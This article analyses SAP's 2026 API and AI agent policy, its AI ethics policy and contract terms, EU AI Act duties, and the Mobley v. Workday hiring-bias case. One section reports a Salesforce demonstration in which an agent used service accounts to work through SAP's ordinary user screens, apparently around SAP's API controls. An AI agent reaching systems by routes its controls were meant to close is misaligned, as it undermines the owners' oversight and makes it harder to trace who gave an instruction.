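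On 9 June 2026, SAP issued a security patch that blocks ODP-RFC, an interface that many companies had used to copy data in bulk to other vendors' systems. The change concerned data extraction, though much of the coverage treated that date as the day the whole policy took effect. In slides of 30 May, SAP (2026) called ODP-RFC the only interface forbidden so far and offered affected customers a temporary opt-out until 31 December. ASUG, the user group for the Americas, adds that customers may still extract the same data through OData, a different protocol that SAP has no current plan to restrict.

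SAP announced no equivalent patch against agents. It relies instead on monitoring, bot detection and talks with the customer, and according to the slides there will be "no automatic blocks or penalty models". The policy says customers "must not" use unpublished APIs, while the slides say customers use them at their own risk. In a dispute, SAP would probably quote the stricter policy against the customer. National Law Review concludes that SAP now has a clearer basis for scrutinising customers' integrations, and that this could put their business continuity at risk.

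SAP's account of the routes it endorses for outside agents changed within weeks. In May, Thomas Saueressig, by then its chief customer officer, told Techzine (*SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*) that outside agents could access SAP systems only by handing their request to a Joule agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for passing tasks between agents. The slides of 30 May add a second route, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent use tools and data directly. A customer can turn selected APIs into MCP tools behind an SAP Integration Suite gateway that checks each agent's credentials, limits its traffic and logs its actions. ASUG's later summary lists both routes for agents, and SAP Business Data Cloud for bulk data.

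### Security or gatekeeping

SAP defends the policy on grounds of load and security. Ted Way, who runs product engineering for SAP's business AI, told Dotson that "open protocols need governed doors." According to the slides, automated traffic has grown several times faster than human traffic, and "shadow agents" that nobody in the company has approved can get past its defences. Klein told ERP Today that SAP has to start throttling when millions of calls arrive at one API (*SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*).

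Forrester rejects these reasons for shutting out competitors. It accuses SAP of making itself the gatekeeper of enterprise AI from a position of weakness. Under the policy, a finance team that uses Microsoft's Copilot to query its own ledger has to go through SAP's software, which can meter the traffic. SAP had not said what this would cost from 2027. Forrester compares the free period to Microsoft's early pricing of Teams, "free to adopt, priced to entrench". It also recalls a 2017 dispute, when customers learned that SAP might charge them for indirect access to their own systems.

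Forrester overstated some of its claims. It wrote that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule agents, yet the same article describes another route, the MCP gateway. It also warned that a manufacturer copying finance data through ODP-RFC would lose the connection on 9 June, although SAP offered an opt-out until the end of the year. The complaint about metering still holds, because SAP sells the gateway as well as the Joule agents.

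SAP's load argument does not fully justify the rule on agents. Excessive traffic is a reason to cap the number of calls, and the policy already provides for such caps for all callers. The security argument is stronger, because an agent chooses its own sequence of actions, so SAP and the customer have good reason to identify it, restrict it and log its activity. That supports a controlled entry point, but does not explain why it has to be an SAP product. SAP replies that the policy requires no particular SAP software and that both protocols are open standards. So far, though, the routes it has set out for agents run through its own gateways. Salesforce took a more open approach in April, announcing that outside agents could reach its data and functions directly, with more than 60 new MCP tools.

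The user group DSAG took a position between the two. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), published two days after the policy, it accepted that SAP had legitimate security concerns but thought the restrictions went further than was technically necessary. Its main complaint was uncertainty. SAP had told it that existing integrations were safe, but DSAG wanted that assurance written into the policy. It pointed out that partners' add-on products often rely on undocumented interfaces, and companies testing AI agents could not tell whether they would be allowed to put them into regular use. DSAG understood that the policy would at first apply mainly to new contracts, but SAP had not settled what would happen at renewal.

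In its May slides, SAP answered part of this by repeating that it did not expect the policy to affect documented uses of published APIs. This explains the policy but is not a contractual guarantee. The slides also did not specify how much data counts as "large-scale" extraction, a threshold Forrester had asked SAP to publish. In October Herzig still described SAP's strategy as open and said its agent gateway gave outside agents "full interoperability". For customers, the price of that access matters as much as the technology, and the free period for running agents in Joule Studio ends on the same day as the ODP-RFC opt-out.

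### The Salesforce demonstration

In the autumn Salesforce showed an agent that entered suppliers in an SAP system by itself. The Slovenian technology magazine Monitor reported the resulting argument on 2 October in *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026). Salesforce said the agent had not called the protected APIs directly but had used service accounts, which are logins for software, to work through the ordinary screens that employees use. Some experts thought this plainly broke the spirit of SAP's policy, while others called it an unregulated grey area. Monitor does not name the experts or include a response from SAP to the demonstration.

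Salesforce has a case on a literal reading, because SAP wrote the policy for APIs and related data interfaces, and a screen designed for people is not obviously either. Companies have also long used simple scripts to fill in business software forms. But SAP's ban on getting around its controls covers "impersonation techniques, or similar mechanisms", which could include an agent that fills in forms as an employee would. The practical risk does not depend on whether the agent uses a screen or an API. An agent that enters the wrong bank details for a supplier does the same damage either way, and if it uses a shared service account, it may be harder to find out who gave the instruction.

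Joule used to work mainly with functions on the server, but it can now also interact with the application's interface in the user's browser, according to *Joule Frontend Actions* (AndreasKunz, 2026), a post on SAP's community site. SAP can control how its own assistant does this, but not how a Salesforce agent does. Still, if it is suitable for AI to work through the interface, SAP will find it harder to object on principle to outside agents doing so. It would do better to write a rule for them than to extend one written for APIs.

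## How vendors and customers share responsibility for business AI

After a feature passes SAP's internal review, SAP sells it to organisations that decide how to use it. Version 3.0 of the Global AI Ethics Policy divides responsibility at that point. SAP (2026) promises "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the AI it delivers follows its principles. Customers are "solely responsible" for using it within its intended purpose and complying with the law.

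This division works in many cases. For example, an employer that uses a tool for suggesting training courses to choose people for redundancy has gone beyond the tool's intended purpose. The division is harder to apply when an employer uses a ranking feature exactly as SAP's documentation describes and still turns away women more often than equally qualified men. The employer may have broken discrimination law, but it cannot inspect or retrain the model. SAP can do both, yet its policy commits it only to reasonable efforts.

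### What the AI Terms ask of customers

SAP wrote the ethics policy for its own staff and some partners. The contract for customers is the two-page AI Terms. The v.5-2024 version, which SAP may since have replaced, requires customers to use AI responsibly, safely and legally, and to follow the product documentation (SAP, 2024). It also bans ten uses, including fraud, unauthorised access, hate speech, malware, impersonation and tracking people without their consent.

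The list only partly matches the red lines in the ethics policy. It does not mention social scoring or interference with elections, and it allows tracking if people consent, though employees often cannot freely refuse when their employer asks. The general ban on illegal activities closes some of these gaps in the EU, where the AI Act prohibits social scoring. In a country without such a law, an employer could build an agent that rates its staff's moral character without violating any specific item on the list, even though SAP's own developers would cross a red line by building the same agent.

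The rest of the contract puts most of the risk from the AI's output on the customer:

- The customer must assess output, including by human review, before relying on it "for any purpose".
- The customer acknowledges that output may be incorrect, biased or unfair.
- Any promise by SAP to cover legal claims against the customer applies to the AI technology but not to its output.
- SAP may add, remove or exchange AI models at any time.
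- SAP may suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or does not follow the documentation.

It is reasonable to expect customers to review a single letter drafted by Joule before using it. Review is harder when an agent sends payment reminders overnight, because the customer bought the agent to avoid reading each one. To check a ranking of 600 applications, a recruiter would have to open some of the 570 that the ranking was meant to let her skip.

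Sudhakar Singh, SAP's head of responsible AI, similarly advised customers to teach users to question AI output and said that "human intelligence and common sense" are always required, according to SAPinsider's *Ethics, Security, and Compliance Drive SAP's Responsible AI Framework*. Users may catch an absurd answer by common sense, but they will rarely notice that a ranking of applicants disadvantages women by a few percentage points, because detecting that takes counts from many applications. Singh's colleague Franziska Dobrigkeit did advise companies that build their own AI products to check the output for bias.

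### What SAP can see

SAP has a practical reason for leaving customers responsible for how they use its AI, since it may not be able to see that use. SAP encrypts customer data, keeps each customer's data separate, and allows only named employees to access specific data for developing new features. Customers who join that development programme can later opt out. Employers want these protections because they would not like a vendor to read their applicants' files. But SAP may therefore not know whether a recruiter read 30 applications or all 600, or whom the company hired. Its logs of Joule's steps and its monitoring of API traffic would not show this either.

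The employer is often better placed to look for bias because it has the applications and the hiring results, but it may lack data on disability or ethnic origin, which EU law protects strictly. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the AI Act, allows deployers such as employers to process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, provided they protect it and delete it afterwards. The article that allows this also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

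### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. SAP is the provider of Joule because it sells the assistant under its own name, even though other companies supply most of the language models. The customer is the deployer, and SAP is also a deployer when it uses such software on its own staff.

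A customer can also become a provider, for example by using Joule Studio to turn a general assistant into an agent that ranks job applicants, a use the Act treats as high risk. Under the amended Article 25, SAP would then stop being the provider of that system, but would have to give the customer technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. SAP would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 AI Terms contain no such statement, but SAP could put one in the documentation that customers must follow.

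The main dates, including those that the EU revised in July 2026, are as follows:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibited practices; duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the EU softened in 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
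| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. An exception applies when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act Transparency obligations for providers and deployers*). An employee who opens Joule will usually know, but a supplier's clerk who receives an email from a Joule agent may not, and never sees the notices in SAP's user interfaces. For this kind of contact, SAP would have to include the notice in the message.

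Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Joule has been on the market since 2023, so it fell under the later deadline of 2 December 2026. SAP's responsible AI page describes visible notices but does not mention machine-readable ones. Fines for failing to mark content can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Three percent of SAP's 2025 revenue is about €1.1 billion.

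None of this helps the rejected applicant, because she never interacts with the ranking feature. The rules for high-risk systems would help her more. The provider of hiring software will have to put it through a conformity assessment, register it, and correct faults. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the employer must do:

- follow the provider's instructions and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
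- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it;
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if it presents a risk as the Act defines it;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Through the reporting duty, SAP would also learn of some problems that it cannot see for itself. But many employers may not be ready. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article published by IAPP, found that deployers often regard compliance as "the vendor's job". SAP's contract and policy assign much of that job to the customer, so each side could wait for the other to test the system.

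The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They kept an exemption for older systems. If SAP puts a hiring feature on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the rules will not apply to that feature. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so Article 26 would not require a private employer to tell applicants about the ranking. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and data protection law applies throughout.

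SAP updates its cloud software often, so the exemption may be short-lived, depending largely on what regulators count as a significant change. One question is whether exchanging an AI model, which SAP has the right to do, would count, since a new model could rank the same applications quite differently even if the screens stayed the same.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing whether a vendor can be liable when its customers reject applicants. Workday, which competes with SAP in personnel software, sells tools that screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him although he was qualified, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Other plaintiffs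 have joined him, and part of the case is now a collective action for workers aged 40 and over.

Workday replied that it was merely a software vendor. On this view, employers make the hiring decisions, and US employment law applies to employers and employment agencies. The argument has some force, because nobody would hold a spreadsheet's maker responsible for the result if an employer used it to sort applicants by years of experience.

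Mobley argues that the employers handed part of the decision to Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it. In July 2024, her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* allowed part of the amended case to proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but she accepted that it could be its customers' agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

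The agent theory is a better fit for software that screens people than for software that only stores their records. It also addresses a problem that no single employer can see. If 100 companies use the same biased tool, each sees one rejection, while the applicant may be shut out of much of the job market. Only the vendor could notice this pattern, provided its contracts allow it to compare customers' results.

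Lin has let more of the case proceed in 2026. In March she allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, thought commentators had exaggerated the order's significance, and in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* she summarized it as "not much, carry on". On a motion to dismiss, a court decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true.

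Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect applicants outside the state. In the latest ruling found, dated 22 June 2026, Lin held that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday allegedly designed, operated and controlled the tools from California (MLex, *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims*, 2026). She also let federal disability claims continue but dismissed some other allegations. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

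Another order, from 29 May, may make that harder to establish. The plaintiffs had asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Privilege may encourage companies to test frankly, because they won't have to give the results to an opponent. But it also lets a vendor advertise careful testing while people who say the product harmed them cannot see what the tests found. In the EU, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law will be able to go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documentation kept under the AI Act.

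SAP is not a party to the case, and a ruling from one US trial court would not bind courts elsewhere. But SuccessFactors also handles job applications, and the agent theory could apply to any vendor whose software filters them. SAP's "solely responsible" clause would probably be weak protection against such a claim, because the applicant never agreed to it.

### Rules and reviews at other vendors

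Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday also write their own AI rules and review their own products. The following describes their arrangements up to 2025, which may have changed since.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, requires teams to complete an impact assessment. The company's Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses, such as systems that affect a person's access to work or credit. This process resembles SAP's, but Microsoft has issued an annual transparency report since 2024 with figures and examples from these reviews, while SAP's responsible AI page includes neither.

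Salesforce has an Office of Ethical and Humane Use and an advisory council that includes outsiders. Its 2023 AI acceptable use policy is stricter than SAP's AI Terms on one point that matters for hiring. Customers may not use Salesforce's AI for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a person makes the final decision. SAP's contract calls for human review of output in general but does not reserve any kind of decision for a person. Salesforce's rule is clearer, but Salesforce, like SAP, would struggle to tell whether a recruiter had considered the applications or just clicked to confirm the ranking.

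Workday has a chief responsible AI officer and a dedicated team. In 2025 it obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard SAP also cites, but the certification did not give Mobley's lawyers access to the bias tests.

### What certificates and rankings measure

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. An outside auditor checks, among other things, whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. SAP says its certificate covers its internal AI governance and key products such as Joule, SAP AI Core (which runs AI models) and SAP AI Launchpad (which customers use to manage them). SAP does not mention SuccessFactors in that description.

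Certification is better evidence than SAP's own description of its process, because someone outside the company has examined the process. But the standard sets no limit on how much more often a ranking may favour men than women. Two vendors could hold the same certificate and accept very different gaps, as long as each had a procedure for deciding what gap to accept. A buyer of hiring software would also need the test results for the particular feature.

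Company rankings are a less direct check on the product. The World Benchmarking Alliance and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which runs a survey with UNESCO, assess what companies disclose about their AI governance. This gives companies a reason to publish their rules, which outsiders can then question. It also favours companies that write good policies, whether or not their product teams follow them.

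The 12.4 percent figure that SAP cites for human-oversight policies belongs in this category. In their handbook, Lombana Diaz and colleagues cite the Thomson Reuters Foundation's work with UNESCO and a report by the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, but do not make clear which produced the figure. A vendor's policy cannot ensure that a customer gives its recruiters enough time to read the applications that the software ranked low.
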